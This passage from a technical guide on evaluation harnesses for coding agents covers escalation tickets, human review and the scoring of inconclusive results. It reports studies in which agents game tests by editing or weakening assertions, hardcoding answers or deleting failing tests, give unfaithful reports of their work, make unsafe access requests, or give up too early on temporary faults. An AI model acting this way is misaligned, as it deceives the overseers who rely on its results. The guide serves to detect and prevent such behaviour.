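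| Inconclusive: requirement not stated | "One check expects a detail that the request does not state. A maintainer will compare them. Leave your code unchanged and do not guess the detail." |

After a crash, the harness needs to tell the agent that the environment failed only if it has used up its reruns. If the first rerun finishes without crashing, the agent can receive the ordinary pass or fail, while the record keeps both attempts.

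Hidden tests limit how much a message can reveal. The "fail" message above includes `average([])` because that input is already in the request. If an input appears only in a hidden test, the harness could report which requirement the code violates without revealing the input. The other messages describe the state of the check, so they need no test details.

None of the studies cited here tests coding agents with all three messages (pass, fail and inconclusive), so the benefit of the inconclusive message is untested. It could reduce unnecessary edits, because it doesn't falsely suggest that the code is wrong. It could also make agents stop too soon. In FixedBench, permission to change nothing made GPT-5.4 mini leave more partial fixes unfinished, and "leave your code unchanged" might have the same effect when the code is wrong but the test crashed. A trial would therefore have to send each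 inconclusive message to agents with correct code and to agents with wrong code, then compare their edits, and their final results once the verifier works again, with those of agents that received a bare "fail".

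## How to let an agent stop and ask for help

An agent can get stuck before any verdict arrives. Suppose it has worked out the two lines that `average` needs, but the system administrator owns `stats.py` and the agent has no permission to change it. Running more commands won't solve this, so the agent should hand the case to a person, and the harness has to give it a way to do so.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, measured how agents handle such obstacles. Their benchmark, ImpasseBench, takes 102 repair tasks from ten Python projects and breaks the environment of each task in up to twelve ways. Eight models worked on the tasks with and without a tool for asking a person for help, which gave 19,371 runs, including some with no fault. The twelve faults form four groups that call for different responses:

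| Fault group | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting fault (six kinds) | The agent can't write to `stats.py` | Check for a permitted solution, then ask for help |
| Testing blocked (three kinds) | The agent can edit `stats.py` but can't read the tests | Save the fix and report that it is untested |
| Temporary fault (two kinds) | The connection to the test environment fails twice, then works | Try again and continue |
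| Bug already gone (one kind) | `average([])` already returns 0 | Check this, report it and change nothing |

If an agent asks for help at the first error, it fails tasks it could have finished once a temporary fault cleared, but if it never stops, it wastes effort on faults that persist.

### How ImpasseBench marks the point of sufficient evidence

To judge whether an agent stopped too early or too late, Chen and colleagues had to define when it had seen enough to identify the fault. Agents meet the fault at different times, so they could not use a fixed number of steps. They wrote a rule for each lasting fault, listing the outputs that together identify it. A program compares the rule with the record of the run and marks the first step at which the agent has seen all of those outputs.

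For the file that the agent can't change, a run might begin like this:

| Step | Agent's action | Output | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open `stats.py` | The code | None |
| 2 | Run `average([])` | `ZeroDivisionError` | None about the fault |
| 3 | Edit `stats.py` | "Permission denied" | First sign of the fault |
| 4 | List the file's owner | The administrator owns it | Sufficient |

Every command or edit from step 5 onwards counts as a call after sufficient evidence. The agent never sees the rule or the mark.

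Other faults require different amounts of evidence. One error is enough for a read-only disk, because the message names the cause. For a missing software package, the agent must see a failed import and a failed attempt to install the package. For a lost connection, it must see three errors in a row, because the temporary version of this fault clears after two. In the group where the bug is already gone, the agent must successfully run something related to the report before it changes the source code. Passing unrelated tests doesn't count.

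The mark shows what the agent's tools had returned, but it doesn't show what the agent had understood or prove that the repair is impossible. The threshold of three connection errors fits the benchmark's temporary fault, but a real outage can last longer and still clear, so a harness needs a threshold based on the outages it encounters.

### What agents do without an escalation tool

Without the escalation tool, the evidence became sufficient in 98.6% of runs with a lasting fault, after about 7.5 steps on average. Only 20.3% of the runs ended within ten steps of that point. Most agents continued, making 38.9 further calls on average, and 34.0% of the runs used up the budget of 80 steps.

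The agents could already end a run honestly, because the tool for doing so let them set a `verified` field to false and explain why in another field. Chen and colleagues attribute the agents' persistence to training that rewards completed tasks. This explanation fits the training methods described earlier, but the researchers did not train any models to test it.

In 3.89% of the runs, the agent also made an unsafe request, meaning it tried to gain access the task did not allow or interfered with the project's existing tests. The researchers counted these requests even if the system refused them. In the runs with lasting faults, they found no unsafe requests before the evidence was sufficient.

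### What the escalation tool changed

The escalation tool ends the run and sends a person a *ticket*, a short structured report. Chen and colleagues also told the agents to use the tool for lasting environment problems that they could not fix themselves. The following results come from 4,271 pairs of runs with lasting faults. Both runs in a pair had the same model, task and fault, and the agent reached sufficient evidence in both.

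| After sufficient evidence | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of further calls | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that ended within ten steps | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Runs that reached the limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request | 3.89% | 0.68% |

The agents took as long to collect the evidence as before, so the difference is in how they used it. The experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the instruction to use it, because the agents always received both. Part of the drop in unsafe requests may also come from shorter runs, which gave the agents less time to make them.

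The effect varied greatly between models. The percentages below cover all runs with a lasting fault, 543 per model in each setting:

| Model | Reached the limit without the tool | Reached the limit with the tool | Change in further calls | Filed a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% | 13.8% | −45.0 | 82.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 25.8% | −30.4 | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 0.6% | −42.4 | 93.7% |
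| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8% | 12.2% | −30.4 | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 0.0% | −8.9 | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.0% | −6.8 | 90.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.6% | 0.4% | −4.2 | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.6% | 0.0% | −0.9 | 19.7% |

The change for Qwen3-Coder-30B was small, but the model usually stopped before the limit even without the tool, ending 96.5% of these runs with `verified` set to false. That is honest, but it isn't a request to repair the environment. A harness that relies on this field should therefore treat "false" as a reason to look for an obstacle, at least when the agent's explanation mentions one.

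### Where the tool did not help

When the tool was available, agents gave up too early in ten of 816 runs in which the connection failed temporarily. GPT-5.6 Terra gave up in nine of these and Kimi in one. The connection would have worked again after two failed calls, but the agents submitted empty patches and failed the tests.

In all ten runs, the agent first encountered the fault while using the file editor. The same two models also first encountered it there in 14 other runs but continued, and eight of those runs ended with a working repair. The early tickets therefore probably prevented a few repairs, though the groups are too small for a reliable estimate. Terra's success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, but the drop did not meet the study's strict threshold for statistical significance.

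The tool made no significant difference when the reported bug was already gone. With the tool, agents either reported that the bug was gone and left the code unchanged, or filed a ticket, in 11.5% of runs, compared with 10.7% without it. The instructions presented the tool as a way to report a broken environment, so an agent facing working code had little reason to use it. Agents need separate permission to say that no change is needed, like the permission that reduced unnecessary edits in the study by Gloaguen and colleagues.

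Agents also rarely filed tickets when a software package was missing, with only two in 264 runs. Some instead tested their code with a substitute for the package, which can be reasonable if they report it. The researchers examined nine runs in which Terra had used a substitute or tested part of the code in isolation, and its reports mentioned the missing package in eight of them.

These results suggest that the instructions should cover more than the tool. A harness could tell the agent:

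> If a command fails and the cause may be temporary, retry it up to twice. If you can make the change but can't test it, save it and report it as untested. If the reported bug is gone, report that and change nothing. If only another person can remove the obstacle, or a test contradicts the request, file a ticket. Any of these reports is an acceptable way to finish.

Each part follows from a problem described above, but the wording as a whole is untested. The limit of two retries is a starting point.

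### When the test itself is wrong

ImpasseBench breaks the environment but leaves the tests correct. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested eight models on nine programming problems whose tests reject valid answers or contain wrong data. The models could read and run some of the tests, and could cheat by editing them or by writing expected answers directly into the code.

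| What the agent received | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither a tool nor a policy | 23.6% |
| A tool for reporting problems | 15.0% |
| A written policy against cheating | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

The policy had a larger effect than the tool, and combining them worked best. Agents filed a report in 16.4% of runs with the tool alone and 26.4% with both. The share of problems they solved did not change detectably. The instructions for the combination also said that the agent "must escalate" a conflict, so that wording may explain part of the result. Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated slightly more often with the tool alone than without it.

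Agents often noticed a problem without reporting it. The full set of 1,800 runs includes a further group given only a brief instruction not to cheat. Across all of these runs, agents raised a concern about the tests in their reasoning or code comments 44.3% of the time, but in their submitted answers only 11.8% of the time. Harness designers therefore shouldn't expect agents to report a faulty test in their closing message unless asked to.

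Of the agents' 154 reports, 153 named the actual fault, according to a language model that compared them with a list of known faults. But every problem in this part of the study had a faulty test. Gomez also ran nine problems with correct tests, but only without the reporting tool, so we can't tell from the study how often an agent with wrong code would blame a correct test. The nine problems with faulty tests are also a small sample, and Gomez left out six models that had cheated in fewer than 8% of runs at the start.

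*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests to contradict the request. Giving models the option to stop and flag the task for a person reduced cheating from 54% to 9% of tasks for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

A request can also be incomplete or contradict itself. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether agents ask about such gaps when they discover them during the work. Its score combines precision (the share of the agent's questions that address a real gap) and recall (the share of gaps the agent asks about).

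```text
score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

The score penalises agents both for asking too many questions and for guessing without asking. Suppose a task has five gaps. An agent that asks 20 questions and covers all five gaps has a precision of 25% and a recall of 100%, so it scores 0.40. An agent that asks one question and covers one gap has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%, so it scores 0.33. An agent that asks five questions and covers four gaps scores 0.80.

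On the benchmark, leading coding agents judged poorly when to ask for help. Training a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward based on the benchmark's score improved both its questions and its success rate. A team could use the same score to compare instructions about when to ask for help, provided that its test cases include some where the agent has no reason to ask.

### Reminding an agent that it is blocked

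Because Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the escalation tool, Chen and colleagues had the harness remind it. They added a program that searches the tool outputs for known patterns, such as a denied edit, a listing that shows the administrator owns the file, and a denied permission change. If all three concern the same file, the harness lists them in a message to the agent and prompts it to consider what it can still do. The harness also supplies a ticket template with the error messages and attempted commands filled in. The agent decides whether to continue, finish or send the ticket.

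The researchers tested this on 102 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with five lasting faults. Both versions of the harness had the escalation tool, but only one sent reminders. When an agent filed a ticket, a script removed the fault and the agent continued with its remaining steps.

| Fault (102 runs per version) | Tickets without reminder | Tickets with reminder | Repairs without reminder | Repairs with reminder |
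|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only disk | 2 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| Full disk | 3 | 14 | 1 | 9 |
| Agent can't change the source file | 4 | 79 | 2 | 43 |
| Agent can't read the source file | 12 | 51 | 4 | 26 |
| Lost connection | 62 | 59 | 32 | 26 |
| All five | 83 | 217 | 39 | 111 |

With the reminder, repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8% of runs. No run succeeded before the script removed the fault, so every repair depended on a ticket. About half of the tickets led to a repair with or without the reminder, which suggests that the reminder helped mainly by producing more tickets. It made no difference to lost connections because the harness didn't send it for them. Repeated connection errors alone don't show whether an outage will last.

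The script also removed each fault immediately and completely. A person would take longer and might misunderstand the ticket, so the benefit in everyday use could be smaller. The experiment tested only one model and did not measure the effects of the reminder and the template separately.

The new harness sent no reminders in 149 runs without a fault, so it raised no false alarms there. The agent solved 49.0% of these tasks with the new harness and 50.3% with the old one. The researchers had planned to accept the new harness only if they could rule out a loss of more than three percentage points. They could rule out only losses greater than 10.7 points, so the harness failed that test. Reminders can't explain the difference, since the harness sent none in these runs.

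A harness can also retry a failed call itself before involving anyone. In a follow-up, Chen and colleagues had it try up to twice more, after waits of one and two seconds. It repeated only certain harmless queries. For anything else, it checked whether the connection worked, because repeating an edit might apply it twice. The connection recovered in all 102 runs with a temporary connection fault, but Qwen3-Coder-30B had also recovered in all 102 without the automatic retries. The retries might prevent early tickets from a model such as Terra, but the researchers did not test them on it.

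### What a ticket should contain

The ImpasseBench ticket has seven fields: category, summary, evidence, attempts, the reason the agent is blocked, the action it requests, and the condition for resuming work. A language model rated 3,149 tickets from runs with lasting faults, and classified 74.1% as giving the recipient enough information to act and the rest as needing clarification.

In 35.7% of tickets, the agent gave an incomplete account of its progress (what it had finished, what remained and what it had tested). Fewer than 1% had an incomplete description of the obstacle, the help needed or the condition for resuming. The form is a likely cause, because it has fields for those three things but none for progress. Gomez's form has no progress field either. Its four fields are the type of issue, an assessment of the problem, the approaches tried and a recommendation.

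The ratings are approximate. GPT-5.6 Terra judged the tickets without knowing which model had written each one, and it rated its own highest. Chen and colleagues did not measure whether human readers would agree. Still, filing tickets often and writing them well appear to be separate skills. Kimi filed a ticket in 82.0% of runs with a lasting fault, but only 52.7% of its tickets were rated sufficient. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the figures were 19.7% and 86.9%.

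KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, estimated how much missing information about progress hinders an agent that takes over a task. They interrupted agents at 181 points in 75 tasks and had a second agent continue with either the unfinished code alone or the code and the first agent's notes. The notes reduced by 20% to 46% the median number of actions and tool results that the second agent needed. The share of solved tasks rose by 1 to 11 percentage points, but this gain was statistically significant for only one of three models.

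Agents that received only the code had to do the most work when the first agent had just edited it after a failed check. An agent that files a ticket after an unexplained "fail" may leave its successor in a similar position. KC and Budathoki tested only handoffs between agents, so the benefit could differ for a human recipient.

Free-form notes saved about as much work as notes with fixed fields. But with fixed fields, the harness can check that none is empty and fill in some from its own records. KC and Budathoki filled in the changed files and the latest test command this way. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a report can misdescribe the work even when the task succeeds. It cites a recommendation by Hasan and Biswas to tie status reports to the record of commands, the code changes and checks of the environment.

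The following form adds progress and verification to the fields used in these studies:

| Field | Content | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Environment, test, request or other | Agent |
| Versions | The code and verifier versions concerned | Harness |
| Obstacle | The failed command or test, with its output | Harness |
| Reason | Why the agent can't resolve it alone | Agent |
| Attempts | What the agent tried and what happened | Harness lists commands; agent explains |
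| Changes | Files changed, and whether they are saved | Harness |
| Remaining work | What is still unfinished | Agent |
| Verification | Checks that passed, failed or never ran on this version | Harness |
| Request | One question or action for the recipient | Agent |
| Resume when | An observable condition for continuing | Agent |

### A sample ticket for a disputed test

Suppose the project contains an old test that expects `average([])` to raise `ZeroDivisionError`. The user has asked for it to return 0, and no code can do both. The agent makes the requested change, leaves the test alone and files this ticket:

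```yaml
type: test contradicts request
code_version: a41f9c
verifier_version: tests-12
obstacle: test_empty_list expects ZeroDivisionError, but average([]) returns 0
reason: The request asks for average([]) to return 0. No code can satisfy both.
attempts: Ran the test twice on a41f9c with the same result. Did not edit the test.
changes: Added two lines to stats.py. Saved.
remaining_work: None if the request is right
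checks_passed: average([]) == 0; average([2, 4]) == 3
checks_failed: test_empty_list
checks_not_run: none
request: Should average([]) return 0 or raise ZeroDivisionError?
recommendation: Change the test to expect 0, unless other code relies on the error.
resume_when: A maintainer answers the question or corrects the test.
```

The ticket lists the result of every check, so the recipient can see that the disputed test is the only failure. It also includes a question that a maintainer can answer without reading the whole run. The optional recommendation comes from Gomez's form.

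A ticket is appropriate when the test and the request conflict, or when passing the test would mean adding something the user may not want. Other differences don't need one. For example, if the user asks for 0 and the agent can read that the test requires `0.0`, it can return `0.0`, which satisfies both, and mention this in its report.

If the test is hidden and the verdict is a bare "fail", the agent can't know whether the test is wrong. One of Gomez's nine problems had a wrong answer only in its hidden tests, and agents almost never identified the fault. In that situation, the ticket should state only what the agent knows:

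```yaml
type: unexplained fail
code_version: a41f9c
obstacle: The verifier returned "fail" without a reason.
attempts: Reproduced the original crash on 7d02be. It does not occur on a41f9c.
changes: Added two lines to stats.py. Saved.
remaining_work: None known
checks_passed: average([]) == 0; average([2, 4]) == 3
checks_not_run: hidden tests, which are not available to the agent
request: Which requirement does the code not meet?
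resume_when: A maintainer names the requirement or corrects the verdict.
```

The harness can attach the hidden test and its output to the reviewer's copy of the ticket without showing them to the agent. It should keep the "fail" on record until someone has examined the case. The agent should receive only confirmation that the ticket arrived. Gomez's tool worked this way, so agents could not use its reply to find out whether the test was faulty.

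## How to choose which results a human reviews

A harness can also send a case to a person without waiting for the agent to ask. This makes sense when a check is still inconclusive after reruns, or when someone disputes a verdict, for example when the agent files a ticket claiming that a test contradicts the request. Reviewers have limited time, so the harness needs a rule for choosing among these cases.

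### When a review is worth its cost

The harness can accept the work, reject it or send it to a reviewer. The cheapest choice depends on four numbers:

- *q*, the probability that the work is correct
- *A*, the cost of accepting wrong work
- *R*, the cost of rejecting correct work
- *H*, the cost of one review

Assume for now that the reviewer is always right. Accepting the work without a review costs (1 − *q*) × *A* on average, because the harness pays *A* only if the work is wrong. Rejecting it costs *q* × *R*, and a review always costs *H*. This gives the rule:

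```text
review when H < the smaller of (1 − q) × A and q × R
```

Suppose a review takes 15 minutes (1 unit), cleaning up after wrong work takes five hours (*A* = 20), and redoing correct work that the harness rejected takes 75 minutes (*R* = 5).

| Probability that the work is correct | Accept | Reject | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 18.0 | 0.5 | 1 | Reject |
| 0.30 | 14.0 | 1.5 | 1 | Review |
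| 0.80 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1 | Review |
| 0.90 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 1 | Review |
| 0.97 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 1 | Accept |

With these costs, the harness should send a case to review when *q* is between 0.2 (*H*/*R*) and 0.95 (1 − *H*/*A*). A review is most useful at *q* = 0.8, where accepting and rejecting both cost 4. If a review cost more than 4, the harness should never request one.

The costs differ between parts of a program. If a mistake in payment code costs 200 instead of 20, the upper limit rises from 0.95 to 0.995, so nearly every doubtful change to that code is worth reviewing.

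The harness can estimate *q* from past cases of the same kind. In the earlier example with 1,000 submissions, 70% were correct, and the verifier failed 10% of the correct ones and passed 20% of the wrong ones. This makes *q* 91% after a pass and 23% after a fail. If the test machine crashes for a reason unrelated to the code, the run adds no evidence and *q* stays at 70%. All three values fall between 20% and 95%, so the rule would send every submission to a person.

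### Reviewers who make mistakes

That result depends on a reviewer who never errs. Suppose instead that the reviewer accepts 20% of wrong work and rejects 10% of correct work. A review then costs *H* plus the average cost of those mistakes:

```text
cost of review = H + 0.2 × (1 − q) × A + 0.1 × q × R
```

The range of cases worth reviewing shrinks to *q* between about 0.59 and 0.91. In the example, only the crashed runs still qualify:

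| Result | Probability that the work is correct | Saved by a perfect reviewer | Saved by the fallible reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 91% | 0.74 | −0.07 |
| Fail | 23% | 0.13 | −3.08 |
| Crashed run, no verdict | 70% | 2.50 | 0.95 |

The loss on failed submissions is large because most of them are wrong, and the reviewer would approve a fifth of the wrong ones.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) examines systems that ask a person to approve an agent's risky actions, and argues that each request uses up the reviewer's attention and makes them more likely to approve without looking. In its demonstration, safety was highest when the system referred only some of the actions. Reviewers also agreed only moderately on which of 125 actions were risky, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

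For example, suppose every case is a crashed run with *q* = 0.7, and the percentage of wrong work that the reviewer accepts equals the number of reviews that day, so a reviewer who does 20 reviews accepts 20% of wrong work. The reviewer still rejects 10% of correct work.

| Reviews per day | Wrong work accepted | Saved per review | Saved per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.55 | 15.5 |
| 20 | 20% | 0.95 | 19.0 |
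| 30 | 30% | 0.35 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 40% | −0.25 | −10.0 |

Here the team should stop at about 18 reviews a day. Most teams don't know how workload actually affects mistakes, but they can measure it by occasionally including cases whose answer they already know.

If human review is limited each day, the harness should rank cases by how much a review would reduce the expected loss and send the top ones to a reviewer. If reviews differ in length, it should rank cases by that reduction per minute of review. The remaining cases can wait or get whichever of the other two decisions has the lower expected loss, but they stay recorded as "inconclusive" until someone settles them.

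The harness should also group cases that depend on the same test. Suppose ten submissions failed a disputed test, and each has a 10% chance of being correct. Reviewing one submission would save 0.5 on average and cost 1. But if checking the test once settles all ten, the review saves an average of 5 for the same cost.

### How closely people review agents' code

Much agent-written code enters projects with little visible review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular GitHub projects and found no recorded review for 61% and visible human involvement in only 16%. A maintainer may have read a pull request without leaving a comment, so these figures don't show how many went unread.

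Human involvement in a pull request seems to depend more on the project than on whether an agent or a person wrote it. In projects with pull requests from both, human involvement was visible in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. But 26% of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a command to fix something, compared with 2% on people's. Counting comments can therefore overstate how much evaluation took place.

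*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) also finds that humans review agents' and people's pull requests at similar rates. The average project merged 34.5% of agents' pull requests and 30.5% of people's without human review, and humans reviewed a larger share of the agents' work as the study went on.

Other measures also suggest that people are reviewing code less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted human review comments per thousand changed lines in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the others. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company where the share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to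 84%. The number of reverted changes grew more slowly than the number of pull requests, so the study found no sudden drop in quality.

A team designing a harness should therefore measure how many careful reviews its people can do before it sets the daily limit.

### Cheaper steps before a person

A rerun takes little compute and removes most failures caused by a temporary fault. If the result stays the same, the harness can ask another agent to solve the task from the request alone. This agent should preferably use a different model, since two runs of the same model may make the same mistake.

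If the second agent's solution passes, the harness has a working patch and no one needs to review that task. A test that rejects every correct solution will reject the second one too, so false failures make up a larger share of the remaining failures, as they do after a repair round.

When both solutions fail, the harness can compare their behaviour. If both return 0 for `average([])` and fail the same test, that suggests the test may be wrong, although both models may have misread the request.

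Next, a second model can read the request, the test and both patches, and judge whether the test requires something the request does not. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) argues that such a review counts only if the harness can show that the second model received all the material, gave a usable answer and was independent of the first model. A normal exit code does not prove any of this. The paper reports three faults in its own system that made an unsuccessful review look successful.

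An automated reviewer can also add to people's work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub Copilot's reviewer, maintainers dealt with about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests. In a harness, the second model should therefore settle a case or add one piece of evidence to it, rather than leave extra comments for a person to sort through.

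### How the SWE-Gym audit staged its checks

Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym training tasks with a sequence of automated checks. They used two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to look for tests that reject correct fixes.

1. Both models rated every assertion in the fail-to-pass tests. They saw the request, the test, the reference fix and the relevant code, but not how often agents had passed the task.
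2. If both found no assertion that could reject a correct fix, the task was cleared without running anything.
3. If both named an alternative fix that the test would reject, each model wrote such a fix as a coding agent and ran the tests on it.
4. If the ratings differed or a model was unsure, each model also reviewed the other's fix, and the two debated once.

Only 374 of the 2,001 tasks went to the last step, which cleared 171 of them. In the end, 1,091 tasks had a test that at least one model still thought rejected correct fixes, and both models thought so for 963. To look for missed cases, the researchers put 79 randomly chosen cleared tasks through the full process. Two had a suspect test, though only one model thought so for one of them.

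Running the alternative fix proves that the test rejects it, but someone still has to judge whether the fix follows a reasonable reading of the request. In step 3, only the model that wrote the fix made that judgement.

Two of the researchers therefore labelled 105 items by hand, without AI assistance and without knowing the audit's verdicts:

| What the audit had concluded | Items | Human judgement |
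|---|---|---|
| Assertion may reject correct fixes | 45 | Both people agreed on 33 |
| Assertion is fair | 30 | One person disagreed on 3, the other on 1 |
| Passing patch is wrong | 15 | One person agreed on 10, the other on 12 |
| Passing patch is correct | 15 | Each person disagreed on 1 |

The two reviewers rarely disagreed with each other, with agreement scores of 0.89 for assertions and 0.86 for patches. They agreed with the audit much more often when it judged a test fair than when it judged one unfair. They upheld 33 of its 45 objections (73%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 59% to 84%), so a harness shouldn't automatically overturn a "fail" because two models object to the test. Skipping human review is easier to justify when both models find the test fair.

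The sample is small, the reviewers had co-written the study, and the models could consult a reference fix, which wouldn't exist for a new request. But the process was cheap, at $1.30 or more per task by the researchers' estimate, excluding one model's agent runs.

### What human review changed, by type of claim

The reliability of an automated finding depends heavily on what it reports. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested how a file of project rules affected four coding agents. Dhuri used programs to search the code for certain kinds of bugs and the agents' closing messages for certain statements, then checked the findings by hand.

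| Claim | Found by program | Overturned | Added by later review | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code contains a bug | 31 | 31 | not searched | 0 |
| The agent said the tests pass | 519 | 6 | 18 | 531 |
| The agent said the task is complete | 292 | 20 | 0 | 272 |
| It said so while failing over half the hidden tests | 15 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
| The agent named what authorised the change | 64 | 27 | 0 | 37 |
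| The agent asked before a destructive action | 7 | 1 | 22 | 28 |

All 31 bug reports were false alarms. Several flagged comparisons of whole numbers of cents, which are safe, and eight flagged database queries that were safe as written. Before the review, the counts seemed to support Dhuri's prediction, with 11 reports for agents without the rules file and six for agents with it.

The last row shows the opposite error, in which the program missed messages that used the phrase "decision needed from a person". The first review covered only what the program had found. A further search found 70 possible misses of various kinds, and Dhuri confirmed 68.

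A harness should estimate *q* separately for each kind of finding and reserve a few reviews for cases picked at random, including ones that raised no alarm. Otherwise the reviews provide information only about the cases its rule selects. Dhuri worked alone and, in the later rounds, knew which setup each message came from, so the exact counts deserve some caution.

### Test changes that always need a person

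An agent can also turn a "fail" into a "pass" by changing the tests. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) describes a system of agents that wrote and repaired tests for a business application's user interface. Seven of its ten groups of tests eventually passed, but two of those seven passed for bad reasons.

In one group, the agent replaced the check `expect(value).toBe(5)` with `expect(value).toBeTruthy()`, which also accepts 4 or 500. In another, the agent deleted a test it could not repair, and the final report showed a 100% pass rate. Without these two groups, the success rate falls from 70% to 50%.

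Lee recommends that a person approve every change that alters what an assertion checks or reduces the number of tests. The cost rule would often miss these changes, because a weakened test passes and makes *q* look high. The evidence comes from one application, and Lee alone classified the results, but the reasoning applies to any agent that can edit its own tests.

The harness can detect many of these changes by comparing the test files before and after the agent's work. In Dhuri's study, a program looked for removed assertions, added instructions to skip a test, and cases where the agent's tests passed but the original tests failed. It flagged 45 of 504 steps (about 9%), all for removed assertions. None of the removals had hidden a failure of the original tests.

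To save reviewers' time, the harness can restore the original tests and run them on the new code. If they fail, the change needs urgent review. If they pass, a person still has to approve the lost coverage, but can review several such changes together. Some edits are legitimate, such as updating the old test that passes only if `average([])` crashes, and the reviewer can approve these by comparing them with the request.

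### What the reviewer sees

Jarmak recommends that a review screen make claims of correctness cheap to challenge. A reviewer who sees only a long patch and a summary saying that everything works has to do all the checking alone. For a disputed result, the screen should show:

- the request and any project rules that apply
- the patch, with changes to tests shown separately
- the disputed check, its output and the code version it ran on
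- results of the same check on the original code, on reruns and on any second solution
- the agent's ticket
- one question to answer, such as "Does the request require a floating-point zero?"

The reviewer should answer that question before seeing another model's opinion or learning who wrote the patch, as in the blind checks above. Jarmak notes that nearly all the human-oversight research used here predates agents that work for long periods, so a team should test its own screen on cases whose answers it knows.

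The review screen also needs more options than pass and fail. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a fintech start-up where an engineer approved two pull requests "with one precondition". The platform recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both were merged before anyone had met the condition. A conditional approval should therefore block the merge until a named check passes. Reviewers also need a "can't decide" option, because forcing them to choose between pass and fail would recreate the problem with pass/fail verifiers.

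### What follows a ruling

Each decision leads to a different correction:

| Ruling | What to correct | What happens to the agent's work |
|---|---|---|
| The code is wrong | Nothing; the "fail" stands | The agent gets the reason and a repair round |
| The test rejects correct work | The test | The harness reruns the same code |
| The request left out a requirement | The request | The agent tries again without losing a repair round |
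| The environment failed | The environment | The harness reruns the same code |
| Acceptable on one condition | Nothing yet | The harness holds it until the condition is met |
| Not enough evidence | Nothing yet | It stays inconclusive and goes to a second reviewer, or the team closes it |

Sometimes neither the code nor the test is plainly at fault. In Dhuri's study, the rules file told agents to require an identifier with payment calls and other requests that someone might send twice, but also to implement exactly what each task asked. Codex applied the first rule even to functions for which the tasks hadn't mentioned it, and its average score on the hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Dhuri considers this reading defensible. In such cases, the reviewer should decide which rule takes priority and correct the file, or the next agent may make the same choice.

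Corrections need checking too. Whenever Zhang and colleagues added a missing requirement to a request, they had models check that the addition didn't give away the solution, then audited the whole task again. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs succeeded. For another 471 tasks, they concluded that changing the request couldn't help, often because the test relied on a private name in the original developers' code. A maintainer would have to rewrite or remove such a test.

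Once the maintainer has confirmed that a corrected test still fails the original code, the harness reruns it on every submission that the old version had failed, since they may all have received the same false verdict. For the averaging function, the ruling could look like this:

```yaml
ruling: test rejects correct work
question: Does the request require a floating-point zero?
answer: No. Nothing else in the project depends on the type.
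decided_by: maintainer
code_version: a41f9c
correction: tests-13 accepts 0 and 0.0; tests-12 accepted only 0.0
checked: original code fails tests-13; a41f9c passes
replaces: fail on tests-12, attempt 1
rerun: all submissions that failed this check on tests-12
```

The old "fail" stays in the log with a link to the ruling. Zhang and colleagues version their task records for the same reason, so that they can correct a verdict if someone disputes it later. The harness also estimates *q* from the stored rulings. If reviewers keep finding that one kind of "fail" was justified, *q* falls for that kind and the harness sends fewer of those fails to a person.

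## How to count inconclusive results in a score

Some runs may still be inconclusive when an evaluation ends, because reruns did not help or no reviewer has reached them. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, of which 60 pass, 25 fail and 15 are inconclusive. An evaluator could report any of three scores:

| Treatment of the 15 inconclusive runs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 60/100 | 60% |
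| Drop them | 60/85 | 70.6% |
| Count them as passes | 75/100 | 75% |

### What each score assumes

The first score is right only if a working check would have failed all 15 runs, and the last only if it would have passed them all. Dropping the runs also involves an assumption, that they would have passed as often as the others. If so, 10.6 of the 15 would have passed, which again gives 70.6 out of 100.

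The outer figures are bounds on the score that a complete set of verdicts would have given. Each inconclusive run would have ended in either a pass or a fail, so the number of passes must lie between 60 and 75. If *P* is the number of passes, *U* the number of inconclusive runs and *N* the number of planned runs, then:

```text
lowest possible score  = P / N
highest possible score = (P + U) / N
```

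Suppose a team will adopt the agent only if it passes at least 65% of runs. The range from 60% to 75% includes that threshold, so the team can't decide yet. It can rerun or review the inconclusive cases until five pass, which would meet the threshold, or 11 fail, which would put it out of reach.

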